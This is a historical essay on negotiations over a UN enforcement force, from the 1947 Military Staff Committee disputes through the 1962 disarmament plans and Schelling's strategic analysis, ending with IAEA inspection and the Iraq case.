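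Johnson based the American case on the war in the Pacific, where the United States had been unable to strike Japan without bases nearby. When it could not find enough land bases, it had used floating ones. He feared that without bases around the world, the UN would have an impressive force that could not reach the places where it was needed.

Gromyko replied that the Charter does not mention bases. He expected powerful countries to use bases to put political pressure on their hosts, and he said that agreements with the Council would make this worse by giving foreign garrisons legal grounds to be there. He also objected to the general guarantee of passage, especially on behalf of small nations. He argued that many of them would have no troops to offer and would contribute mostly facilities and rights of passage, so they should be free to set the terms.

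Moscow later worried about small nations, but in 1944 it had wanted the right to compel them to provide bases for the Council's forces. At that time it expected those forces to restrain a revived Germany. By 1947 it was more worried about American bombers, with some reason. In early 1946 the American Joint Chiefs had wanted forward bases from which to bomb a possible enemy, and a base that a country opened to UN contingents could have served the same aircraft under national orders.

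The western delegations tried to address the concern about sovereignty with Article 27, under which a country would keep its sovereignty, control and command over any base it offered. The Soviet Union rejected this too. Gromyko could not have accepted the guarantee without conceding that there would be bases.

Article 32 raised a similar problem about where the contingents would be stationed in peacetime. Britain, China and the United States wanted to let each country station its contingent anywhere it had "legal right of access". Johnson regarded the existing spread of national forces around the world as a natural advantage for the UN. The Soviet Union wanted every contingent to stay within its own country's borders, except in former enemy states. This rule would have allowed Soviet troops in occupied Germany but not, for example, American aircraft in a friendly country that had not been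 an enemy.

France would have let countries station forces only in their own territory, in former enemy states, in strategic areas chosen by the Security Council, and in countries that had granted access in an agreement registered and published by the UN. This would at least have prevented secret agreements from serving as a legal basis for access, and it looks like a possible compromise. Gromyko dismissed it along with the American version. He argued that a foreign garrison put pressure on its host whether or not the agreement was public, and that some people had trouble telling legal access from illegal access anyway.

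He claimed that equal contributions would solve the problem of distance, because all five powers would hold similar forces on their own soil. This would have spread the force across several regions, but a suitable unit might still have been too far from a crisis. Johnson's proposal would clearly have allowed a faster response, while the Soviet proposal did more to stop a country from using its UN contingent as an excuse to keep troops abroad. Neither side offered a rule that would have met both concerns.

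### Deadlines for withdrawal

The delegations also disagreed about when troops should leave after an operation. For Article 20, the four other powers wanted them to return to their agreed locations "as soon as possible", and the Council would set the dates for withdrawal to begin and end. The Soviet Union wanted them back in their own countries within thirty to ninety days, unless the Council decided otherwise. It also proposed an Article 21, which the other four rejected, giving thirty more days to any forces still on territory lent for their use.

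Gromyko said that the phrase "as soon as possible" would become a pretext for keeping foreign troops in other countries. Such disputes had already reached the Council in its first weeks, when Iran complained that Soviet troops would not leave its territory and Moscow supported a complaint against Britain over Indonesia. Geib thinks the Iranian case helped persuade Soviet leaders to resist any growth in the Council's powers.

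Because of the veto, the two texts differed more than their wording suggests. Under the Soviet text, troops had to go home when their time ran out, and any permanent member could veto an extension. The western text required the Council to set the dates for withdrawal, which meant that a permanent member could block any date proposed. The troops would still have had a duty to leave as soon as possible, but their government could have argued for years about what was possible. Each side therefore preferred the rule that would favour it if the Council could not agree.

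A fixed deadline would have worked reasonably well against an ordinary invasion, in which the troops drive an army back over a border and then leave. It would have been less suitable for atomic enforcement, because an air raid on an illegal enrichment plant might take a day, but preventing anyone from rebuilding it could take years. If the Council counted only the raid as the task, the troops would have had to leave under the Soviet deadline long before those years were over. If it also counted preventing reconstruction, they could have stayed indefinitely under either text.

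### Recall in an emergency

Article 17 would have let a country take back its contingent for self-defence or a national emergency, provided it resumed its obligations as soon as it could. China and France wanted this right, but Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opposed it.

France and China may have supported a right to recall troops because of their own wars. France was fighting in Indochina and the Chinese government was fighting the Communists at home, so both could easily imagine needing every division. A right of recall would also have made it easier for any legislature to promise troops.

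But Article 17 would have made the Council's force unreliable when a crisis was most serious. The text did not define a national emergency or say who would declare one, so each government would presumably have decided for itself. If a great power seized an atomic plant, its neighbours would have had good reason to declare an emergency and bring their soldiers home. The contingents the Council had planned to use might then have been guarding their own borders. Moscow, London and Washington could all see this problem, even if their motives for opposing the article differed. Their opposition is the clearest case in the report of the three agreeing to limit what a contributing government could do.

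The Council never discussed the article. The American government, like the French, worried about losing troops it might need elsewhere, so later that year its officers advised it to promise very few.

### The estimates of 30 June 1947

The Council took up the report in June. It provisionally adopted the articles that the committee had agreed on, some with small changes to the wording, and then turned to the disputed ones, where debate stalled on Article 11. On 25 June the Council asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the force's size, which might have shown whether equal contributions were realistic.

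The officers replied five days later. A news report in The Harvard Crimson, *U.N. 'Police' Force* (1947), gives the figures, none of which committed a government. The Soviet officers gave no estimate because they thought the Council should agree on principles before it discussed numbers. The Soviet figures in the table come from Geib, who took them from a 1957 book by William Frye and gives no date.

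| | United States | Britain, with China agreeing | France | Soviet Union (later figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 | 600 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 | not given |
| Total aircraft | 3,800 | 1,200 | 1,275 | at least 900 |
| Ground forces | 20 divisions | 8 to 12 divisions | 16 divisions | 125,000 men |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 | not given |
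| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 | not given |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 | 5 to 6 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 | 24 |
| Escort vessels | not given | 48 | 30 | not given |
| Minesweepers | not given | 24 | 30 | not given |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 | not given |

The United States wanted about three times as many aircraft as Britain or France. An American division had about 14,000 men, so twenty divisions would have had about 280,000, close to the 300,000 that Geib reports. At the same strength, the Soviet figure of 125,000 men would have made about nine divisions, well within the British range. The Soviet and British figures for bombers and destroyers were the same.

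When the Soviet Union produced its figures for the size of the force, they were closer to Britain's than Britain's were to those of the United States. If all five powers had to make roughly comparable contributions, a larger force would have cost each of them more, and Geib cites an interpretation that Britain, China and France preferred a small force because they could not afford large shares.

The Soviet figures also divide fairly evenly by five. Each power would have supplied 25,000 men, 120 bombers, 60 fighters, about five destroyers and a cruiser. That may be a coincidence, but equal shares made some sense for a force of this kind, which could have dealt with a small aggressor if all five powers had the units to spare. The American force needed unequal shares because it was large and relied on ships and aircraft that some of the other powers did not have.

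The American estimate must have looked suspicious in Moscow. Gromyko had just told the Council that the dangerous countries were defeated and occupied, yet the Americans thought that the UN might need 1,250 bombers. The Americans could answer that the UN had to be ready to act anywhere in the world, and that a large force would deter aggressors. But the UN could not lawfully use the bombers without Soviet consent, and it hardly needed so many just to intimidate small countries.

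### Whether the force would have had atomic weapons

There is no sign that anyone in these negotiations proposed atomic weapons for the force. They do not appear in any of the 41 articles or in the June estimates. Even when Johnson described how Japan had been "brought to her knees", he credited long-range air forces, landings from the sea and carriers, and did not mention the bomb.

The American officers were familiar with the idea. In August 1946 one of them, General Kenney, had privately suggested to Baruch's team that the United States hold a stockpile in trust for the committee's force, but this apparently never became an American proposal to the other four powers.

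The agreed articles would not have ruled out a contingent armed with atomic bombs. Contingents were to come from each country's best-equipped units, and in 1947 the best-equipped American bomber units could carry atomic bombs. If contributions only had to be comparable, the United States could have offered such a unit and kept command of it and its weapons until the Council called for it. The Soviet rule of equal contributions would have required an exception, because no other country had atomic bombs.

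Washington had good reasons not to mention atomic bombers. It was asking other countries in the Atomic Energy Commission to accept a world without national atomic weapons, and Baruch's team had never settled whether the UN should keep any. Offering atomic bombers would have forced the Americans to decide publicly. It would also have confirmed Gromyko's warning that unequal contributions would let one power dominate the force.

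### The end of the talks

The estimates did not resolve the disagreement over Article 11, and neither did the committee's reply on 7 July to a request to explain what it meant by "initial" contributions. The Security Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947. It never reached the other disputed articles or adopted the report as a whole, so its approval of the agreed articles remained provisional. The subject stayed on the Council's list of pending business.

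The dispute over equal contributions, in Article 11, could block everything else because other decisions depended on it. Negotiating the special agreements required an estimate of the total force under Article 7, which the Soviet Union would not finally accept until it had secured equal contributions. The Council might have tried to settle bases, locations or withdrawal first, but the disputes over those arose from the same suspicion. Gromyko had told the Council in June that the whole question of forces was more political than technical.

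According to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996), the United States shifted in mid-1947 from trying to cooperate with the Soviet Union to containing it. On 26 July, eleven days after the Council's last discussion, Truman signed the National Security Act, which reorganised the American armed services. Among other duties, the Act required the Joint Chiefs to represent the United States on the Military Staff Committee. They were therefore legally obliged to help plan a joint force with the Soviet Union while preparing to resist it.

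The UN Military Staff Committee kept working on its estimates of the force's strength and composition, and supplemented them in its *Letter from the Chairman of the Military Staff Committee to the Secretary-General* (1947), dated 29 August. In September George Marshall, who had replaced Byrnes as Secretary of State, asked the American officers on the committee to justify the proposed American contribution. He wanted reasons that would persuade the American delegation to the General Assembly to support the figures.

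In *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*, Ridgway (1947) recommended that the army contribute a corps of two divisions, which the Joint Chiefs had approved. With supporting troops, the corps would have 50,000 to 60,000 men. He considered this the smallest unit that suited American power and prestige, could fight for long periods, and could provide the hospitals, mail and recreation that Americans expected for their soldiers.

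A single division would have been cheaper, but Ridgway worried about who would command it. A corps would have a senior American general who answered directly to Washington and was under only the operational control of the allied commander-in-chief. A lone division would almost certainly have a foreign officer between it and the commander-in-chief. If that officer were Russian, Ridgway expected him to use American troops "with a brutal disregard for the value of American lives". The American public might then force the government to withdraw the troops, and the UN operation would collapse.

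Ridgway did not want to give more than these reasons required. Once Congress had approved the corps and the Council had called for it, the troops could go anywhere in the world, and the United States could not use them elsewhere even if its own interests demanded it. He wrote that "we would have to write it off" from the forces then available. Marshall read the secret memorandum the same afternoon.

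Ridgway had recognized that the real drawback of an international force was that a soldier committed to the UN was not available to his own country. France and China had tried to limit this drawback with a right to recall their troops. The United States opposed that right but limited the drawback by offering only two divisions, a tenth of the twenty that American officers had told the Council it needed. Under the comparable rule, the United States could have made up for this with aircraft and ships, but other countries would still have had to provide the remaining eighteen divisions.

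His caution is understandable, because the army was short of men. It had to occupy Germany and Japan and keep a reserve at home, and Condit writes that Truman and Congress would not pay for the forces that containment seemed to need. In the strategy they adopted over the following years, the Joint Chiefs accepted that Western Europe would be lost at the start of a general war. A government with such plans was unlikely to give the Council a large army, whatever Gromyko conceded on Article 11.

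In his annual report for 1947–48, Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, suggested a guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men that could protect UN missions and supervise votes. He said it would not be a striking force or a substitute for the forces promised in Article 43. The Soviet Union still called it an illegal armed force, and Lie later recalled that the idea was too radical for many other governments. Those governments eventually accepted an unarmed Field Service to handle transport and communications.

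The Military Staff Committee never settled the disputes in its report. Its talks on the Council's forces broke down in August 1948, two months after the Soviet Union vetoed the Atomic Energy Commission's reports.

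## Plans for a world peace force under general disarmament, 1950–1963

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, less than two years after the talks on the Security Council's forces broke down. The Council had no troops to send, so it recommended that members help the South, and in July it asked the United States to name a commander. It could pass these resolutions only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings to protest Nationalist China's occupying China's seat. He returned on 1 August and could then veto any further action.

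Sixteen countries eventually sent fighting units to Korea. The United States supplied about half of the ground troops and more than nine-tenths of the air power, so one country dominated the operation, as Gromyko had warned in 1947. On 30 November, after China had entered the war, Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration. Attlee, who had British soldiers in Korea, flew to Washington to seek assurances. Although the operation was carried out in the UN's name, the UN had no say in whether atomic weapons would be used.

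### Forces by invitation

The General Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950. It allowed the Assembly to meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force, if a veto stopped the Security Council from acting against a breach of the peace. The resolution also asked each member to keep units "so trained, organized and equipped that they could promptly be made available" to the UN when the Council or the Assembly recommended it.

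Uniting for Peace let each government decide whether to provide forces when a crisis came, according to its own constitution, whereas special agreements under Article 43 would have bound it in advance. The resolution also allowed a country to use the units it set aside for the United Nations in self-defence. France and China had wanted a similar freedom in the disputed articles of 1947. Few members set aside any units. A second part of the resolution asked the Security Council to revive Article 43, but the Council never considered the request, according to the United Nations study of that article. The Assembly also rejected a proposal to use Article 106, under which the five powers were to consult on joint action until the Article 43 agreements existed.

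Baruch had wanted a way to condemn a great power that no veto could block. From 1950, a two-thirds majority of the General Assembly could do this, but the Assembly could only recommend punishment, and the Soviet Union had already tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

After Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 and vetoed action in the Security Council, the General Assembly set up an Emergency Force of about 6,000 lightly armed soldiers, who entered Egypt with its government's consent to supervise the ceasefire. The League of Nations had done something similar in 1934, when it sent about 3,300 troops to keep order during a vote in the Saar, a territory on the German border. According to *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020), those troops never had to use their weapons. Both forces did well where the local authorities had accepted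 them, but a government caught building an atomic bomb would have been very unlikely to let such a force in.

### Clark and Sohn's world police

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, had advised Stimson during the war. In 1944 Stimson told him to go home and work out how to prevent the next war. Clark's *A Plan for Peace* (1950) included fairly detailed proposals for a UN peace force, which he developed with Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, in *World Peace through World Law* (first published in 1958). WFM Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* praises the book as practical because it takes the form of amendments to the UN Charter. Readers could see, article by article, what governments would have to sign.

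Under the plan, nations would have cut their armed forces by a tenth each year for ten years, until they had only police. As they disarmed, the UN would have built up a Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 full-time professionals, with a larger reserve of partly trained people. The Assembly would have set the exact size each year.

The soldiers would have been volunteers who joined the UN directly, mostly from smaller countries. No nation could have supplied more than 3 per cent of the force. At full strength, that meant at most 18,000 Americans and 18,000 Russians, and at least 34 nationalities. Stassen would have allowed one country to provide a fifth of his air force. With a 3 per cent limit, the UN could have lost every soldier from the country it was fighting without much weakening the force.

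Individual recruitment also removed a weakness in the 1947 design, in which a British general could have asked London whether to obey an order. Albert Einstein had made this point about an earlier French plan in 1932, saying that an international police force should not consist of national units dependent on their own governments. Clark and Sohn also had an answer to Muniz's point about national industry. They would have equipped the force at first with weapons that nations gave up, and later with weapons from the UN's own factories.

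The plan called for main bases on easily defended islands or peninsulas. To avoid a dangerous concentration of troops, it would have divided the world into 11 to 20 regions and kept 5 to 10 per cent of the standing force in each. Five officers from smaller nations would have directed the force under a civilian Executive Council of 17 members, which would have replaced the Security Council. Important decisions would have needed 12 votes, including majorities of both the larger nations' members and the other members, and no country would have had a veto.

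The Peace Force would not normally have had nuclear weapons. A separate UN Nuclear Energy Authority would have stored a small number, and the Assembly could have released them only if someone had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. Admiral Leahy had suggested a similar rule to Baruch in 1946, though he would have waited until a bomb had fallen. Under either rule, the UN would have had to deal with a half-built bomb factory without nuclear weapons. Urey and Szilard had complained that Stassen's bombers would threaten a city over a missing shipment of uranium. Both rules avoided this, but UN soldiers might have had to fight their way to the factory.

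Clark and Sohn answered more of the questions left over from 1946 than any government did, but their plan required a world authority with its own army, taxes and courts, and an Assembly that voters would eventually elect directly, with seats weighted by population. Each permanent member of the Security Council would have had to ratify the amendments that ended its veto, and great powers that trusted one another enough to do that would have needed the force much less.

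### The McCloy-Zorin principles

Governments took up total disarmament after Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed it to the General Assembly in September 1959. He wanted every country to disband its armed forces within four years and keep only police with small arms. The Security Council or the Assembly would consider any violation, but Khrushchev assumed that states without weapons could not fight, and his programme included no international force to act on a decision by either body.

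President Kennedy sent John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, to negotiate principles with Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. They met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961, and announced eight principles on 20 September. The United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) reprints them. The principles called for general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order. States would disarm in stages, each with a time limit, so that none gained a military advantage along the way.

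An international disarmament organisation would check compliance. Its inspectors could go wherever verification required, and no government could veto their entry. This went well beyond the periodic visits Gromyko offered in 1947. But the American and Soviet governments disagreed about what inspectors needed to see. McCloy wanted them to verify the weapons a country still had as well as those it destroyed, since a count of scrapped bombers does not show how many remain. Zorin regarded this as espionage against countries still armed. To get an agreement, McCloy left the sentence requiring such checks out of the joint statement, and he recorded his objection in a letter the same day.

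The seventh principle obliged states to provide "agreed manpower" for an international peace force with "agreed types of armaments". The force was to be able to "deter or suppress any threat or use of arms" that violated the purposes of the UN. Moscow had therefore accepted an international force in principle. But the word "agreed" left unsettled the questions that had divided the Military Staff Committee in 1947, including the size of the force and its weapons. The principles also did not mention who would command it.

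### The American outline of 1962

Kennedy presented an American programme to the General Assembly five days later. The U.S. government's *Freedom From War* (1961) explains why the programme included a peace force: "Nations are unlikely to shed their means of self-protection" unless they have another way to protect their interests. The United States presented a longer version at a disarmament conference in Geneva on 18 April 1962. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) sets out three stages of disarmament.

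| | Stage I: three years | Stage II: three years | Stage III: period to be agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major national armaments | Cut by 30 per cent | Cut by half again, leaving 35 per cent of the original number | Eliminate, except non-nuclear arms for internal order |
| American and Soviet forces | Reduce to 2.1 million each | Reduce to 1.05 million each | Keep only forces for internal order and manpower for the UN |
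| Nuclear weapons | Stop making fissionable material for them | Reduce stocks and register the remaining weapons | Eliminate |
| UN Peace Force | Negotiate an agreement to create it | Create it in the first year, then strengthen it | Strengthen it until "no state could challenge it" |

The Peace Force would have begun operating while the United States and the Soviet Union each still had between one and two million men and a nuclear arsenal. If either had stopped disarming during the second stage, the force could not have compelled it to continue. The other superpower's remaining weapons would have been the real deterrent until some point in the third stage, when both countries became weaker than the UN. A government that doubted who controlled the force would presumably have stopped disarming just before that point.

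Under the United States plan, an international Control Council would have reviewed progress at the end of each stage of disarmament. If a permanent member of the council said that the conditions for moving on were not met, the stage could have continued for up to three more months. The question would then have gone to the Security Council, where permanent members had a veto. In August 1962 the United States changed this rule so that a transition would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Control Council, including both the United States and the Soviet Union (Neidle 1963, *Peace-Keeping and Disarmament*). Either superpower could have halted the process alone, but Britain, France or China could not. Eberstadt had privately liked the idea of an American veto over American disarmament in 1946, and by 1962 the United States was offering the Soviet Union the same protection.

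Under the outline, every "militarily significant" state had to join the treaty before the second stage could begin. France had a seat at the Geneva conference but refused to take it, and the Communist government in Beijing was not a member of the UN. Other states therefore had good reason to court both governments, but the outline gave neither of them a reason to join quickly.

It tried to settle McCloy's dispute with Zorin through an idea of Sohn's. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the total forces in each, without revealing where they were. Other countries would then choose which zones to inspect, and the host would disclose exact locations only after they had chosen. Suppose a country has 30 zones and inspectors visit nine in the first stage. If it has hidden weapons in one zone, the inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of choosing it. If it has spread them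 over three zones, the chance of choosing at least one is about 67 per cent. The country could keep most of its secrets early on, but would risk being caught if it cheated on a large scale. The method still depends on inspectors recognising a hidden depot once they are in the right zone.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's outline planned the destruction of tanks in annual steps but gave almost no detail about the force that would replace them. A later agreement was to define the force's "purpose, mission, composition and strength", along with its command, bases, money and weapons. In the meantime, governments would examine whether they could promptly conclude the agreements called for in Article 43, which they had failed to conclude for 17 years.

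The plans lacked detail because a detailed design would have given every delegation something to reject. But governments were supposed to give up their own protection in exchange for the force, and they could not judge that exchange without knowing who would give the orders.

### The Soviet draft

The Soviet government had submitted its own draft treaty on 15 March 1962. The draft set a four-year schedule for disarmament, later extended to five years. In the first stage, countries would have destroyed the missiles, aircraft and ships that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in the second, the nuclear weapons themselves. At the end, they would have kept only limited contingents of police, or militia, with light firearms.

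The same police would have formed the international force. Under Article 37, states would have made contingents available to the Security Council through agreements under Article 43 of the Charter. In the earlier stages, they would have offered units of their regular forces, stationed in their own countries. In 1947 the Soviet Union had also wanted contingents kept at home. Zorin told the Geneva conference that a disarmament treaty would "establish all the necessary conditions" for putting Article 43 into practice. His argument had some merit, because the disputes over bases and equal numbers of bombers would have mattered much less once states had given up their bombers.

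The command was a new but unpromising idea. Representatives of the three main groups of states, by which Moscow meant the Communist countries, the Western alliances and the neutrals, would have shared it equally and made every decision by agreement. A permanent member could already have vetoed an operation in the Security Council, but this arrangement would also have let any of the three groups stop an operation after it had begun, perhaps in the middle of a landing. Alva Myrdal of Sweden also objected to wording that treated the non-aligned countries as a bloc, which they did not want to form.

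The Soviet proposal for a three-part command followed a dispute over the UN force in the Congo. The UN sent troops to the newly independent country in 1960, with Soviet support. Moscow soon accused Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, of using them against the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom it favoured. Khrushchev then demanded that three officials, one from each group, replace the Secretary-General. The three-part command would have placed a similar check on the peace force by dividing control of it among the same groups.

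At Geneva, Zorin described the American proposals as an attempt to set up a supranational authority "acting in favor of those who would be at the head of it". When Joseph Godber of Britain said that it was no good creating "a world safe for bandits", Zorin complained that Godber was treating modern states as potential criminals, and said that the conduct of states could not be compared with that of individuals. This argument would leave little for even the Soviet force to do. Acheson had also thought that states differed from criminals, but had concluded that enforcement against a great power meant war.

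### Nuclear weapons for the force

The contingents in the Soviet plan would have been policemen with light firearms, so they could not have had nuclear weapons. The American delegate, Charles Stelle, told the conference that his government would take no position on whether its proposed Peace Force should have them until there had been more thought and negotiation. Krishna Menon of India said that his country would never agree to an international force that used nuclear weapons.

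Baruch's team had reached the same impasse with the American officers in August 1946, and the problem had since grown worse. In 1946 one country held all the bombs, and it had only a few. By 1962 the United States alone had more than 25,000 warheads. A government that hid 1 per cent of an arsenal that size would have kept about 250 weapons, and past production records were not accurate enough to rule this out. A Peace Force with only conventional weapons would have been helpless against such a country, even if it could have outmatched every declared army in the world.

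That is a strong argument for arming the force, but any faction that gained control of a nuclear-armed force would have ruled a disarmed world. Conant had worried about this in 1945. Clark and Sohn's plan to store the weapons separately would have reduced the danger by requiring two organisations to cooperate, unless the same majority controlled both.

The delegates spent little time on these questions. Neidle, who served in the American delegation, counted four major statements on peacekeeping by the United States that spring, two by Britain and one by India. The superpowers drafted texts before they had agreed on the policy, putting each side's preferred words in brackets.

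### Schelling's questions about strategy

In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (Foreign Affairs, April 1962) and *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist known for his work on threats and bargaining, asked what an international force would do in a crisis. In the later essay, he warned against expecting an ideal strategy for such a force, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union struggled to find strategies for themselves.

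He assumed that the force would have to deter both war and rearmament. Small wars were the easier case. To replace the protection that the superpowers got from their own nuclear weapons, the force needed a credible way to stop a large country. Otherwise the great powers might still deter one another through their ability to rearm, and the force would add little to that deterrence.

One method was to defend the victim where it was attacked. Against a populous country, this would require either an enormous army or nuclear weapons, which the force would have to use on the territory it was defending. Schelling thought a threatened country might prefer to surrender. Local defence was also of little use against rearmament, which involves no invasion. A blockade might work if the country depended on imports, but the United States and the Soviet Union had most of what they needed at home.

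Another option was to invade and occupy the offending state. At its maximum of 600,000, Clark and Sohn's standing force would have had one soldier for about every 300 Americans or 350 Soviet citizens, even if it had left every other region unguarded. In peacetime, no single region would have held more than 60,000. That might have been enough to seize a few laboratories and factories in a country with no army, but not to govern a hostile population for years while making sure that nobody rebuilt them.

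Bombing an illegal plant would have required fewer soldiers, though the force would have had to know where the plant was. Schelling thought nuclear punishment was probably the easiest capability to give the force, but it would have been hard to make anyone believe the threat. An international force would have no cities of its own to lose, which might make it bolder than a national government. But an offender with a few bombs could threaten cities in other countries, and the officials in charge of the force would have to decide whether to risk them, a problem NATO had not solved even among allies.

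Schelling also considered stationing the force inside the large industrial countries. Clark and Sohn had preferred islands, where bases would be hard to attack. Units near a country's main arms factories and power stations could have occupied or wrecked them within hours, before its government had time to rearm. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal board had dismissed an international guard as a token because the host's army would overwhelm it. General disarmament would have removed that army, one of the few ways it clearly made the old problem easier. But the host would still have had perhaps hundreds of thousands of police, and control of the roads, food and electricity. Citizens of a country that had done nothing wrong would also have had to live with a foreign garrison able to shut down their industry.

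### When a large state rearms

Engineers would still know how to make bombs after a treaty had eliminated them. In his 1962 article, Schelling argued that disarmament would replace the arms race with a possible race to rearm. If the first country to rearm could win a decisive advantage, even a peaceful government would have to start as soon as it suspected its rival of rearming. If several countries could rearm at about the same speed, and none could easily destroy another's factories, a country would gain less by starting first. He therefore thought planners should consider how evenly the ability to rearm was distributed, as well as how many weapons remained.

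This was close to the strategic balance that the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed for atomic plants. Neither the American nor the Soviet plan used it. Both required governments to dismantle their weapons factories or convert them to peaceful uses, but neither addressed which countries could convert them back fastest. The American standard of a force that "no state could challenge" compared the UN's strength with a state's strength on the day it finished disarming. A large industrial country might have been much stronger after a year of secret rearmament.

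Suppose, with invented numbers, that the UN has 500,000 well-armed soldiers and a large country has 300,000 police. Once the country starts rearming openly, it can train and equip 100,000 soldiers a month. The UN has a clear advantage on the first day, but after five months it faces an army as large as its own, in addition to the police. If the UN's council takes three months to decide and two more to assemble the troops, the UN loses most of its advantage before any fighting starts. It would have to act on early and uncertain evidence, as Baruch had wanted, or depend on other countries rearming too, in which case its force would mainly give national armies time to prepare.

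Planning for such a war would itself have been awkward. In a footnote to *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, Schelling observed that NATO could not openly acknowledge some contingencies, or plan for them, because they were too politically sensitive. The UN's planners would have needed one plan for fighting the United States and another for fighting the Soviet Union. Both governments would have had representatives on the body supervising the planners, so the plans could hardly have stayed secret from either.

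He left open who would control the force. He assumed that a political body would sit at the top with an executive below it, but nobody had decided how independent the commanders would be. He wondered whether distrustful politicians would do as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion and appoint generals to command on alternate days. The Soviet draft had come close to such an arrangement with its three-part command.

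Who controls the force matters more than what weapons it has, because each way of controlling it makes it either weak or frightening. If the great powers keep a veto, the force can act only against countries that none of them wants to protect. If a majority can give the orders, a superpower has to disarm and then trust a vote it may lose. A commander free to act without a vote could respond quickly to a rearming state, but a disarmed world would have no way to stop him if he were wrong. Clark and Sohn chose majority control and restricted it with quotas. The Soviet government kept the veto and added a second one. The American outline postponed the decision until Stage I, when governments would already have begun to destroy their weapons.

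The Geneva negotiators never got far enough to have to resolve questions about a peace force. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union concentrated on smaller agreements. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect most violations with its own instruments. It provided for no inspectors or international force, and any party could withdraw on three months' notice.

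## Nuclear inspection without an enforcement force, 1957 to 2026

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, six years before the test ban treaty. The agency, which has no troops, helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects nuclear plants to check that they do not use that help for military purposes.

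At first the Agency's inspectors went only where a government had asked for help or inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly expanded their work. Every member of the treaty except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all its nuclear material under Agency safeguards. Those five are now also the permanent members of the Security Council. Because the treaty does not forbid them to have nuclear weapons, it avoided the problem the planners of 1946 had struggled with, which was how to punish a great power for making a bomb.

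### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Suppose a country enriches uranium for its power stations and reports its stocks to the Agency. Inspectors then find traces of highly enriched uranium in an undeclared workshop. The government says the traces came in on imported equipment, but the inspectors do not believe it.

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 governments, decides by simple majority whether a breach has occurred, and no member has a veto. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, even without proof that the government is making a bomb. Unlike Baruch's offence of wilful interference, this standard requires no judgement of a government's intentions.

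The Board must then call on the government to remedy the breach, and must report it to all the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, describes this report as compulsory. But the Statute sets no deadline, and in Iran's latest case the Board took fifteen months to send the report.

The Agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back, and the members can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. A country that no longer needs the Agency's help loses little from these penalties, and the Agency has no way to take back materials or equipment that the country refuses to return.

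Stronger measures have to come from the Security Council, which now has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act, with no permanent member voting against. The Council can order every UN member to stop selling the country arms or nuclear equipment, or to freeze its assets. National customs officers and banks carry out such orders. The Council can also authorise military action, but member states have to supply the forces.

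This system resembles the inspection plan that Gromyko offered in June 1947 more than it resembles Baruch's. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may build its own enrichment plant if it declares it, so governments argue about what a plant is for. The Authority that Baruch proposed in 1946 would have owned all such plants.

The Agency's inspectors also have narrower access. In the Agency's own projects, they may go "at all times to all places and data". But the Statute also requires the Agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States", and the standard agreements limit most routine visits to agreed points in declared plants. The Agency can request a special inspection elsewhere, but if the government refuses, the inspectors can only report the refusal to the Board.

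One idea from 1946 survived in the Agency's Statute, which requires the Agency to protect any fissionable material it holds against "forcible seizure" and to store it so that no country or region has a large amount. The Statute also allows for guards. These rules have hardly mattered, because governments never handed over much material. The Agency's main stock is a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, about 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to just under 5 per cent, all at one site.

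The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. Romania and Libya had admitted their breaches, and the Security Council took no action over Syria. The other three cases, Iraq, North Korea and Iran, show which enforcement measures the Council was willing to take.

### Iraq after 1991

During the 1980s, inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year. They did not know that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at the research centre that held the declared material. The Agency discovered how much it had missed only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed.

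The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 was not the force promised in the UN Charter. Each government had decided for itself whether to join, and an American general commanded most of the coalition. In August 1990 the Security Council had asked governments whose ships were enforcing an embargo to use the Military Staff Committee "as appropriate". Resolution 678, which authorised war that November, did not mention the committee, according to a later part of the United Nations study of the relevant Charter articles.

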